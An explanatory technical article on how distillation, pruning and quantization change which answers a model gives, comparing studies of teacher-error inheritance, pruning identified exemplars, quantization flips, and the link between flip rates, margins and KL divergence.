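Distillation can remove far more mistakes than a student inherits from its teacher. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, particle collisions produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. A jet tagger is a classifier that picks out the jets produced by top quarks from a much more common background. The experiments need taggers that need little compute, so Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, distilled six teachers into five small students.

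They set each tagger's threshold so that it accepted half of the true top jets, and counted the background jets that it accepted by mistake. These are the averages over three runs for a small transformer (the kind of network behind most language models), with and without their strongest teacher:

| Background jets that the student accepts | Without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher correctly rejects them | 303 | 100 |
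| Teacher wrongly accepts them | 211 | 235 |
| Total mistakes | 514 | 335 |

Distillation made the student repeat 24 more of the teacher's mistakes but removed 203 others. In all 30 pairings, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained alone. Students also copied mistakes specific to their own teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had.

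This too is negative asymmetric transfer by Mason-Williams and colleagues' definition. The teacher wrongly accepts only about 310 of the roughly 200,000 background jets in the test, so 24 more shared mistakes raise agreement on its wrong answers by nearly 8 points. The 203 removed mistakes raise agreement on its right answers by about 0.1 points. The student seems mainly to copy errors when judged by these rates, even though it makes a third fewer mistakes. An engineer therefore can't use the asymmetry alone to judge whether distillation did more harm than good.

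The teacher's strength also matters. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, students generally gained more from stronger teachers. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiments, the teacher was no more accurate than a student trained on labels, and the most accurate student learned from equal probabilities instead of the teacher's. On the larger ImageNet, distillation from a teacher with 80.9% accuracy raised a smaller student's accuracy from 68.0% to 70.3%, while equal probabilities raised it only to 68.4%.

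### Does closer copying make a better student?

Two studies from 2025 seem to give opposite answers. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) used three methods to distill language models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On the mathematics and commonsense tasks, they measured how often student and teacher gave the same final answer, and correlated this with student performance. The correlation was weak on most of the 14 tasks but clearly negative on two sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith (−0.63) and SVAMP (−0.37), where better students tended to agree with the teacher less often.

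Lanzillotta and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong positive correlation between how much distillation increased a student's agreement with the teacher and how much it improved the student's accuracy. They trained pairs of identical students on the same fraction of the teacher's data, one on labels and the other on the teacher's probabilities.

The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Lanzillotta and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the amount of data, so many of their students were far less accurate than the teacher. With 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images, the student trained on labels reached 35.4% accuracy and the distilled student reached about 61%. A network trained like the teacher, on labels for all the images, reached 74.4%.

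Some of that correlation follows from arithmetic, because the gap between two models' accuracies limits how often they can agree. A student with 35.4% accuracy can agree with a teacher with 74.4% accuracy on at most 61% of images, while a student with 61% accuracy can agree with it on up to about 87%. When the teacher is much better than the student, a student that improves a lot usually does so by matching more of the teacher's correct answers.

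Ramesh and colleagues pooled students of different sizes, trained with different methods. By "performance" they seem to mean the gain from distillation, since elsewhere they describe results with that label as improvements. On mathematics, the gain depended heavily on size, averaging 10.4% for the smallest Qwen student (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.2% for the largest (7 billion). A pooled correlation can hide or even reverse the relationship among students of one size. Ramesh and colleagues also used the student's total agreement with the teacher, whereas Lanzillotta and colleagues subtracted the agreement that a student trained on labels reaches anyway.

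The teacher's information can be important even when the correlation is weak. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to a teacher's logits, one student's score on mathematics fell from 55.9% to 5.9%. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that label smoothing added less than a point on CIFAR-100 at every dataset size, while distillation added 25 points with a tenth of the data and 2 with all of it. The teacher helped much less in Mason-Williams and colleagues' image experiments, where equal probabilities often gave the best accuracy. Temperature may explain some of the difference. Lanzillotta and colleagues tried temperatures up to 100, which make even a confident teacher's probabilities informative, while Mason-Williams and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 1.

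### When a student should disagree

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a student's deviations from its teacher can improve its accuracy, as long as they aren't arbitrary. They suggest looking for ways to encourage useful deviations, for example by changing the temperature according to how confident the teacher is on each input.

Among the jet taggers, ParT was the weakest of the six teachers and wrongly accepted about 510 background jets. The small transformer distilled from it repeated 372 of those mistakes, corrected roughly 135 and made 87 new ones, so it made about 50 fewer than its teacher. Forcing it to agree with ParT on every jet would have made it worse. Similarly, the most accurate TinyImageNet student in the first table agreed with the teacher ten points less often than the distilled student did.

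This argument applies when someone can check the answers and wants as many right ones as possible, but not when the student has to replace the teacher. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, points out that a student can match its teacher's benchmark score without keeping the behaviour that made the teacher reliable. Its confidence may be poorly calibrated, or it may refuse different requests. A hospital that tested how often a teacher declines to answer doubtful cases can't assume that a more accurate student declines the same ones. Wang cites a test of distilled code models that found behavioural differences of up to 62% that accuracy scores did not reveal.

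Wang acknowledges that some teacher behaviour is better lost, and proposes that developers name the abilities that matter for the intended use, measure whether the student kept them, and justify the losses they accept.

Even an improvement in a student can mislead researchers who study it to learn about its teacher. For example, the reasoning that a student writes out may not be its teacher's. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant correlation between how closely the wording of the two matched and how well the student performed. The students of the altered Shakespeare teacher show the problem more clearly. The student with w = 0.1 wrote "tha" no more often than a network that had never learned from that teacher. It was a better language model than its teacher, but anyone who examined it for the teacher's faults would have missed the one that the researchers had planted. The student with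 w = 0.9 reproduced the fault, so it was much more useful for studying the teacher, even though it modelled English less well.

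## Pruned image classifiers and the pictures they change their minds about

A pruned network might change fewer of the original network's answers than a distilled student does, because it can keep the weights that aren't pruned, while the student has to learn the answers from examples. Whether it does depends largely on how much training accompanies the pruning.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues published the best-known study of the question, *Selective Brain Damage*, in 2019 and later revised it as *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* The figures below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

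### Thirty networks on each side

Separately trained networks disagree on some images even without pruning, so comparing one pruned network with one unpruned network would mix the effect of pruning with chance. To reduce this problem, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet without pruning and another 30 for each level of pruning. They pruned by gradually setting the smallest weights to zero during training until the target share of weights had been removed.

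For every test image, they found the most frequent answer among the 30 unpruned networks and among the 30 pruned ones. If the two answers differed, they called the image a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE. The definition ignores the correct label, so it includes changes from one wrong answer to another. (*As easy as PIE* (2025) applies it to pruned language models.)

They also tested whether pruning affected some classes more than others. For each class, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, then checked whether the average difference differed significantly between the two groups of 30 networks.

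| Version | Accuracy | Changed images, of 50,000 | Classes significantly affected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| Unpruned, weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |

Pruning affects some classes much more than others. In the paper's first version, which has slightly different counts, removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by 4 points, but accuracy fell by 17 points on muzzles and rose by almost 5 on CD players. Relative to that average drop, 337 classes did better and 245 did worse, so the classes that did worse tended to differ from the average by more.

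The unpruned networks were already wrong on most of the images whose predictions changed after pruning. They had an accuracy of 39.81% on the images that changed at 90% pruning and 28.74% on those that changed at 50%, compared with about 77% on the whole test set.

With only two classes, every changed prediction either corrects an error or introduces one, so it is easiest to see how these changes cancel out. Hooker and colleagues also trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. At pruning levels from 30% to 90%, accuracy on the images whose predictions changed was between 50% and 53%, so corrections and new errors were nearly equal in number. Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.66 percentage points, from 94.73% to 94.07%.

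### What people saw in the changed images

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers at an industry research lab to describe 1,230 ImageNet images, a balanced mix of changed and unchanged ones. The volunteers did not know which were which. These percentages are from the paper's first version:

| Property | Changed images | Unchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the picture | 62% | 40% |
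| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 41% | 7% |
| Wrong or inadequate label | 22% | 12% |
| Blur, overlaid text or other corruption | 11% | 13% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 4% | 4% |

The revision reports that corrupted and abstract pictures were also more common among the changed images, which these percentages do not show.

Some of the changed answers are harmless. A photograph may show both a paddle and a canoe, but the test counts only one as correct, so a network that switches from one to the other can lose a point without giving a worse answer. If the label is wrong, a network can also lose a point by switching to the correct answer.

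The gap for fine distinctions may come partly from the question volunteers were asked. They judged whether three labels were close in meaning, presumably the official label and the two groups' answers. On an unchanged image the two groups' answers are the same, so volunteers would have been comparing at most two different labels.

Confusing a rock crab with a fiddler crab matters if someone uses the classifier to tell crabs apart. In medicine, the difficult cases may be the important ones. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) tested four pruning methods on medical images and found that the damage from each method depended on how common a class was. Testing only on clean images can also understate the harm pruning does on poor-quality ones. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, removing 90% of the weights cut accuracy on images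 with impulse noise from 42% to 25%, four times the drop on clean images.

### How many images would change without pruning

Taking the most frequent answer of 30 networks removes much of the chance variation between training runs, but not all of it. Suppose 55% of networks trained the same way would label an image "paddle" and 45% would label it "canoe". The most frequent answers of two groups of 30 such networks would differ about 41% of the time, even without any pruning. With a 70%–30% split, they would differ only about 2% of the time.

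The images whose predicted class changes by chance are therefore mainly those on which networks are almost evenly divided. Accuracy is likely to be low on such images, and people are likely to find several objects or similar classes in them. So the human study shows which images are unstable, but it is weak evidence that pruning made them unstable.

A direct check would compare two unpruned groups of networks. The closest comparison in the paper is the row for 16-bit storage, which comes from a separately trained group. Its average accuracy was only 0.03 points lower, yet the answers changed on 2,019 images. Most of these changes probably come from training a new group rather than from rounding to 16 bits. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, found that running a language model in a 16-bit format changed only 2 of its 2,294 answers.

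By this rough standard, removing 30% of the weights had no detectable effect on the number of changed images, and removing half added fewer than 200. Removing 90% changed about two and a half times as many images as the 16-bit comparison, more than training a new group can explain.

The evidence about classes is stronger. A test at the 5% level, repeated for 1,000 classes, should flag about 50 of them by chance. It flagged 58 for 16-bit storage and 68 for 30% pruning, both close to that number, but 170 for 50% pruning. Pruning half the weights therefore shifted accuracy between classes, even though it barely raised the number of changed images.

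### Pruning and retraining

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) separates the effects of pruning and retraining more directly. Engineers usually train a pruned network a little more to recover its accuracy, which also changes its answers. Zhang pruned a trained vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, and trained it for two more epochs on the ImageNet labels. An unpruned copy received the same extra training as a control.

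| Version | Accuracy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 100% |
| Extra training only | 81.6% | 90.0% |
| 50% of weights removed, then extra training | 81.6% | 90.4% |
| 70% removed, then extra training | 80.4% | 87.8% |
| 90% removed, then extra training | 61.5% | 65.1% |

Extra training alone changed 10% of the answers, and removing half the weights first did not increase this. Someone who measured only the pruned network would have attributed all of these changes to pruning. The kind of retraining also mattered. When Zhang retrained the network with 70% of its weights removed by distilling the original into it instead of training it on labels, it agreed with the original on 90.7% of answers.

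The pruned networks in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (Kim, 2026) had even more training of their own. Kim trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the largest 20% of its weights. Kim then reset those weights to their values from before training and trained them again without the others. The resulting network, called a lottery ticket, had 94.39% accuracy, compared with 94.53% for the original, and gave a different answer from the original on 4.8% of images.

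Retraining alone might produce roughly this much disagreement. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that separately trained networks disagreed about as often as they made errors, and Kim's networks had an error rate of about 5.5%. Keeping a random 20% of the weights in each layer gave almost the same accuracy as keeping the largest 20%. Kim does not claim that sparsity alone caused the changes.

Kim also measured how pruning changes which images a person reviews. Some systems accept a classifier's confident answers automatically and send the rest to a person. Kim set a confidence threshold that sent about 10% of images to review with the original network, then kept it for the pruned one. About 8.5% of images moved between automatic acceptance and review, more than changed their label. Many of these moves offset each other, so reviewers could see different images without their workload changing.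 Kim proves that two models can give the same top answer for every image and still differ on any share of these decisions, because agreement on the top answer doesn't constrain confidence.

### Damage from the pruning itself

Zhang also tested pruning without retraining by removing 70% of the transformer's weights in one step. Accuracy on the class "American alligator" fell from 92% to 48%.

Before pruning, Zhang had found a circuit for each of 100 classes, a small set of the network's internal nodes that is enough to reproduce its decisions about that class. Restoring the removed weights inside the alligator circuit returned accuracy to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the drop in the correct class's log probability, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. The pruning method ranked weights without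 regard to class, but classes depend on different weights, which helps explain why pruning damages some classes more than others. Classes with larger circuits also tended to lose more accuracy at 90% pruning.

Uneven damage can also come from an avoidable choice of pruning method. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied small networks that detect intrusions in connected devices from tables of data. Most of the uneven damage came from pruning layer by layer, including the small first layer, which the standard method for large image networks does not prune. A smaller part seems to be inherent in pruning, so the paper qualifies Hooker and colleagues' result without overturning it.

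### Deleting parts of a small decision model

Khan and Tiwari made the cleanest measurement of pruning without retraining, on text instead of images. Their model, Laya, has 421 million weights and 28 main layers. It reads a text, a question and several named options, and gives each option a probability. They altered copies of one trained network and compared each copy's answers with the original's. Rerunning the original with the inputs grouped or ordered differently changed none of its 2,294 answers, so they could attribute every difference in a copy's answers to the alteration.

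The test included 1,494 synthetic questions, covering tasks such as routing support tickets, and most of them resembled Laya's training data. The other 800 questions came from public benchmarks and were unlike anything in its training.

| Alteration, without retraining | Accuracy, synthetic | Answers changed, synthetic | Answers changed, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Last 6 layers deleted | 87.2% | 0.7% | 9.1% |
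| Last 8 layers deleted | 86.9% | 2.4% | 24.2% |
| Smallest 30% of weights set to zero | 85.2% | 7.6% | 29.4% |
| 4 of 16 attention heads removed per layer | 73.7% | 27.4% | 56.8% |
| 10% of feed-forward units removed per layer | 78.2% | 18.3% | 51.5% |

Which layers were deleted mattered more than how many. Deleting only the first layer changed 70% of the synthetic answers. The number of layers that can be deleted safely also depends on the model. Deleting the last six changed 3.7% of all answers from Laya, but 21.4% from a similar model built on a different base network.

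On the public questions, deleting eight layers changed 194 answers: 53 went from right to wrong, 57 from wrong to right, and 84 from one wrong answer to another. Almost a quarter of the answers changed, but accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. Few of those answers were worth preserving, however, because Laya got only 37% of these questions right, and guessing would get about 25%.

Laya's answers to the public questions were so unstable because its margins were often small. On 59% of these questions, its first choice was less than 2.7 times as likely as its second, compared with 4% of the synthetic questions that resembled its training data. As with Hooker and colleagues' images, compression was more likely to change answers that the original model had got wrong. On the synthetic questions, nine kinds of compression changed an average of 11.5% of its wrong answers and 1.7% of its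 right ones.

A pruning method can change the probabilities less than another and still change more answers. Khan and Tiwari deleted layers one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal changed the probabilities least. After eight deletions, average total variation on the synthetic questions was 0.21, compared with 0.61 when they deleted the last eight layers instead. Yet this method changed 10.9% of the answers, while deleting the last eight layers changed only 2.4%. Felicio's finding that the flip rate roughly equals total variation therefore does not hold for this kind of pruning.

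Deleting the last layers mostly made Laya less confident while leaving its options in the same order. Dividing all the logits by a single temperature largely corrected the lowered confidence. With six layers deleted, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the synthetic questions from 39.2% to 3.6%, without changing any top answers.

### Retraining restores accuracy but not the answers

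Khan and Tiwari then retrained shortened copies for two epochs, either on the correct labels or on the original's probabilities. The accuracies here are for the 1,221 synthetic questions that resembled the training data:

| Layers deleted | Retraining | Accuracy | Answers changed, synthetic | Answers changed, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 88.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | None | 87.6% | 2.5% | 24.2% |
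| 8 | Labels | 89.6% | 7.0% | 24.8% |
| 8 | Original's probabilities | 88.5% | 5.8% | 23.9% |
| 12 | None | 54.6% | 44.0% | 62.5% |
| 12 | Labels | 88.1% | 9.7% | 44.4% |
| 12 | Original's probabilities | 87.4% | 8.6% | 45.0% |

After 12 layers were deleted, retraining on labels brought accuracy back to within 0.1 points of the original, but almost one answer in ten was still different. With only eight layers deleted, the network was still a close copy of the original before retraining. Retraining made it more accurate than the original but less like it.

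Training on the original's probabilities preserved slightly more answers than training on labels. With 12 layers deleted, the difference was not statistically significant on the familiar questions. It was larger on 273 synthetic questions whose answer options had not appeared in training, where 11.4% of answers changed after training on probabilities and 15.4% after training on labels. On the public questions, at least 44% of answers changed with either method. Khan and Tiwari retrained only on the original training questions, so broader data might have preserved more answers.

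## Quantized language models that keep their benchmark scores

Khan and Tiwari's retrained copies regained their accuracy but still answered differently from the original. Quantized language models are often not retrained. Engineers round the weights, run some benchmarks, and treat the result as the same model if the scores hold. The 2024 paper by Dutta and colleagues that introduced the term "flips" tested whether this is safe.

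### Six ways to round a model

They applied six quantization schemes to five chat models, three from the Llama2 family and two from the Yi family, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each quantized model with its 16-bit original on seven benchmarks. In most cases accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The original version of the largest model, Llama2-70b, scored 63.17% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each.

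| Scheme | Change in accuracy (points) | Correctness flips | All changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights only | −0.01 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.55 | 3.32% | 4.61% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | −0.24 | 3.73% | 5.04% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights only | −0.45 | 4.26% | 5.88% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights only | −0.76 | 4.05% | 5.91% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.65% | 8.08% |

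Only the first scheme left the model nearly unchanged. The other two 8-bit schemes, which also round activations, produced more than twelve times as many flips. This suggests that rounding activations was the main cause of flips at 8 bits, although the schemes differ in other ways too.

Llama2-70b in 4 bits kept exactly the same accuracy as the original, 74.9%, on Winogrande, where the model picks which of two nouns fits a sentence. Yet 5.8% of its answers changed. Of the 1,267 questions, 37 went from right to wrong and 37 from wrong to right. This is a clearer example of hidden change than the highest flip rate that Dutta and colleagues highlight, 13.6%, which comes from the chat version of Llama2-7b under SmoothQuant. That model also lost 2.4 points on MMLU. Under the same method, the version without chat training lost 8 points, with 28.5% flips.

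Larger models had fewer flips. With the 4-bit bitsandbytes scheme, the flip rate on MMLU fell from 10.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama2 to 5.7% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Easier benchmarks also produced fewer flips.

Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern when they pruned Llama2-13b. On MMLU, they confirmed earlier findings that a language model can lose its last few layers without losing benchmark accuracy, but flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed. They also tried Wanda, which removes weights that are small or multiply small activations. As they removed more weights, accuracy barely changed and flips rose steadily. SliceGPT, which deletes whole rows and columns from the model's weight matrices, caused many flips even when it deleted very little.

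### Answers that take more than one word

On a multiple-choice test the model only has to pick an option. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks it to write out several steps of working and finish with a number. Flips were much more common there:

| Model | Precision | Accuracy | Correctness flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 16-bit | 69.5% | – |
| | 8-bit | 69.5% | 12.4% |
| | 4-bit | 50.3% | 31.7% |
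| Llama2-70b | 16-bit | 54.6% | – |
| | 8-bit | 54.3% | 14.3% |
| | 4-bit | 52.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama2-70b chat | 16-bit | 43.3% | – |
| | 8-bit | 42.6% | 12.5% |
| | 4-bit | 44.2% | 18.3% |

The 8-bit version of Cohere's model Command R+ solved exactly as many of the 1,319 problems as the original, but each version solved 82 that the other got wrong.

On TriviaQA, where the answers are short facts, only 2 to 5% of answers flipped. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the questions being easy for the models, which got 75 to 82% of them right. Answer length probably matters too. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so one changed token can change the rest of the working. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future*, measured this effect in models that take both images and text as input. Once the original and the quantized version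 had chosen different tokens, their predictions differed 2.8 to 3.9 times as much as when both continued the same text. Some of the GSM8K flips may also be noise, because server settings alone can change a model's answers.

Dutta and colleagues then tested open-ended writing with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests, and had GPT-4 grade each reply out of ten. All six quantized versions of Llama2-70b chat scored between 6.80 and 7.23, below the original's 7.43. On the second, harder part of each request, the worst version scored 6.39, compared with the original's 7.35.

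These scores are noisy, though. The 8-bit GPTQ version changed only 0.39% of MMLU answers but still lost 0.2 points on MT-Bench. SmoothQuant flipped 8.7% of Llama2-13b's MMLU answers, yet the model gained 0.35 points on MT-Bench. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading, and the same noise could account for some of the losses. All six versions of the largest model moved in the same direction, which is stronger evidence.

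The researchers also read the replies. When asked to extract the variable names from some equations, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama2-70b both listed pi as a variable. When asked for a story that opened with a given sentence, the 4-bit version opened with something else. The researchers found problems like these in about 30 of the 80 requests, though they acknowledge that their reading was subjective. They conclude that a high flip count is a sign that the model's behaviour has changed, which may or may not hurt a particular use. If the use closely resembles the benchmark, they say, accuracy may be enough.

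### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

It is hard to see why rounding would correct nearly as many wrong answers as it spoils right ones. A model that gets most questions right has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. And when a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, only one of the three other options is right. Random changes should therefore lower accuracy noticeably.

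Dutta and colleagues base their explanation on the margin between the model's best and second-best options. On MMLU, Llama2-70b's margin averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small disturbance can reverse only a small margin, so wrong answers should change more often. As expected, the 4-bit version changed 13.2% of the original's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones.

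For every 10,000 questions, the original gets 6,317 right and 3,683 wrong. Rounding changes about 316 of the right answers, all of which become wrong. It also changes about 486 of the wrong answers, and accuracy depends on how many of those land on the correct option. If the new answer were a random pick from the three remaining options, a third would. The actual share was about half. One can work this out from the totals, because 5.65% correctness flips and a loss of 0.78 points together mean that 2.4% of all questions went from wrong to right. The table shows how much each fact contributes:

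| Assumption about the original's wrong answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% change, a third of them to the right option | 316 | 61 | −255 |
| 13.2% change, a third of them to the right option | 316 | 162 | −154 |
| 13.2% change, half of them to the right option | 316 | 243 | −73 |

Under the first assumption, accuracy would fall by about 2.5 points. Wrong answers change more often than right ones, which reduces the expected drop to 1.5 points. When they change, they also become correct more often than chance would predict, which reduces it to 0.7 points, close to the 0.78 that Dutta and colleagues measured.

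When quantization changes a model's answer, the new answer is right more often than a random guess would be, because it is usually the original model's second choice. When a model is wrong by a small margin, its second choice is often right.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a flip loses. Suppose a model is calibrated, so that its probabilities match how often each answer is right, and it gives B 41% and C 39%. If rounding makes it answer C instead, its chance of being right falls by two percentage points. In general, swapping the top two answers of a calibrated model lowers its expected accuracy on that question by the margin between them. Rounding mostly swaps answers with small margins, so even many flips reduce accuracy only slightly. Llama2-70b was overconfident on MMLU, since its average margin alone, about 0.64, exceeded its accuracy. Its margins therefore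 overstate the accuracy lost in a swap.

The cancellation is not a law. Let A be the original's accuracy, r and w the shares of right and wrong answers that change, and h the share of changed wrong answers that land on the correct option. Gains equal losses only if

(1 − A) · w · h = A · r.

The more accurate the original, the harder it is for corrected answers to offset newly wrong ones, because the original has fewer wrong answers to correct. Yi-34b scored 74.9% on MMLU. Its 4-bit version changed 19.4% of the wrong answers and 6.0% of the right ones. About 60% of the changed wrong answers became correct, but the score still fell by 1.6 points. Corrections also fail to offset losses when quantization changes the model enough to reverse confident answers, which are mostly right. In the 4-bit version of Command R+, about 25% of all GSM8K problems went from right to wrong, and only 6% went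 from wrong to right.

When the original model has low accuracy and low confidence, quantization can correct almost as many answers as it makes wrong. When Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya, their small decision model, to 4 bits, 171 of its 800 answers to public benchmark questions changed. Of these, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong answer to another.

Correctness agreement is the share of questions that both models get right, which is cell d divided by N in the two-by-two table at the start. For Llama2-70b and its 4-bit version, it is about 60%. Only 8.1% of the answers changed. The remaining 40% is much larger than that because it includes all the questions that both models got wrong. Correctness agreement can't exceed the accuracy of the weaker model, so a low value may only mean that the test is hard. Dividing it by the original's accuracy gives a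 more useful measure, the share of the original's right answers that the 4-bit version also got right, which here is 95%.

### Near ties become coin tosses

The margin also explains which answers flip. Suppose the original prefers its top answer by a margin m, now measured in score, and rounding adds a random amount ε. The new margin is m + ε, and the answer flips when this falls below zero. If ε follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the chance of a flip is

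P(flip) = Φ(−m / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a margin of zero the chance is 50%. It is 16% when the margin equals σ, 2.3% at 2σ, and about 0.1% at 3σ.

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tests this on two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in many words of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. After 4-bit quantization, 47% of LLaDA's choices with a margin below 0.1 flipped, as did 51% of Dream's, both close to the 50% of a coin toss. With σ fitted to each model, the curve differed from the observed flip rate by an average of 0.1 percentage points for LLaDA and 0.8 for Dream. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applies the same equation to reward models, which score other models' answers.

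An engineer can compute margins from the original alone, before compressing anything. How well they identify the answers at risk depends on how hard one rounds. Khan and Tiwari checked this on Laya's synthetic questions. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen flipped question had a smaller original margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one, where 50% would mean that margins say nothing:

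| Bits per weight | Answers changed | Flipped question had the smaller margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 98% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 97% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 91% |
| 3 | 15.3% | 78% |

Mild rounding flips almost only near ties. Rounding to 3 bits adds enough noise to reverse many answers that had looked safe. Low-confidence answers also flip more often. Across six kinds of compression, an average of 23.4% of answers flipped in the fifth of questions where Laya had been least confident, compared with 2.6% in the fifth where it had been most confident. A system that already sends doubtful cases to a person would catch many of these flips.

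Researchers disagree about what rounding does to the margins themselves. Wu and colleagues, in work that Khan and Tiwari describe, propose that quantization shrinks them roughly in proportion:

new margin ≈ c · (old margin) + b, with c usually below 1.

They report that this line predicts the flip rates of 16 language models. Shrinking the margin can't flip an answer by itself, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive c is still positive, but a smaller margin means that less noise is enough to flip the answer.

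Laya's margins behaved differently. Khan and Tiwari found that rounding the weights shifted the margins downwards, by 0.02 at 8 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits, with more scatter at lower precision. The margins hardly shrank, as c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01. Noise with no preferred direction could produce part of such a shift, because when a question has several options, the noise raises some rivals and lowers others, and the new margin is measured against the highest rival. Deleting Laya's last eight layers shrank its margins to about a ninth of their original size but flipped only 2.4% of answers, compared with the 11.6% predicted by the fitted line.

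*HiFA4* (2026) offers some evidence of narrower margins in a quantized language model. It compares a 16-bit model with two versions that run attention, the step in which a model relates words to one another, in 4 bits. On questions that all three answered correctly, the simpler 4-bit version had visibly smaller margins than the original. Neither accuracy nor a count of flips would show this difference, but a second disturbance, such as another compression step, could flip some answers that the original would have kept.

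If rounding mostly promotes a close second choice, the quantized model's new mistakes should resemble the original's. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports this for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Only 0.18% of the quantized agents' failures were of a kind the originals never produced, and the two sets of failures had a correlation of 0.97. The 4-bit versions failed 1.3 to 2.0 times as often as the originals at each stage of a conversation. A list of the original's rare failures is therefore a good guide for testers to what will go wrong more often in the quantized agent.

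### Why perplexity hides changes too

Besides accuracy, engineers usually report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text. It equals e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each actual next token, so lower is better. Because perplexity is an average over tokens, it can hide changes much as accuracy does. A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.4 each has a perplexity of 2.5 on them, and it still does if compression changes those probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8.

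Dutta and colleagues plotted how quantizing Llama2-13b changed the log probability of each token in a text. The changes were spread fairly evenly around zero. To show how much such balanced changes could harm predictions without affecting perplexity, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's log probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, but the share of tokens the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 58.2%, then to 42.5% and 21.5%.

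This experiment overstates the problem. After noise is added to the log probabilities, the probabilities no longer sum to 1, and perplexity seems to have stayed constant only because nobody rescaled them. Rescaling increases the loss, on average, by the KL divergence between the original and noisy distributions. Dutta and colleagues report KL divergences of 0.20 and 1.86 for the first two noise levels, so rescaling would give perplexities of about 7.0 and 37.

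Perplexity can therefore detect this kind of noise, but it rises only slightly when the noise is small. If the original model's probabilities matched the text perfectly, the logarithm of perplexity would rise by exactly the KL divergence between the two models. A KL divergence of 0.01 would raise perplexity by 1%, from 5.70 to 5.76, which few people would worry about. In Felicio's measurements, the same KL divergence comes with changes to roughly 1 to 6% of token choices, depending on the model and the text.

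### Flips follow the square root of KL divergence

Felicio measured this relationship in the 802 altered copies of 19 models mentioned at the start. The models had 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the alterations included several kinds of rounding and pruning, layer removal, and random noise in the weights. Felicio gave the original and the copy the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token at every position. An early disagreement therefore couldn't change the text that followed, as it can when a model generates text freely. These flip rates are per token, while Dutta and colleagues' rates are per question.

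The ratio of the flip rate to the average total variation had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. If compression moves an average of 4% of the probability at each position, the top choice changes at about 4% of positions. KL divergence doesn't convert as simply, because the flip rate grows only with its square root.

The reason is how each quantity responds to a small disturbance. Suppose compression moves every score by about ε:

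1. The margin between the top two tokens also moves by about ε. Only tokens whose margin was smaller than that can flip. If margins near zero are spread evenly, doubling ε doubles the number of such tokens, so flips grow in proportion to ε.
2. Each probability moves by an amount proportional to ε. Total variation adds up the sizes of these moves, so it also grows in proportion to ε.
3. KL divergence counts the moves with their signs. Probabilities must sum to 1, so every gain comes with an equal loss, and at first order the two cancel. What is left grows with ε².
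4. Flips grow with ε and KL divergence with ε², so flips grow with the square root of KL divergence.

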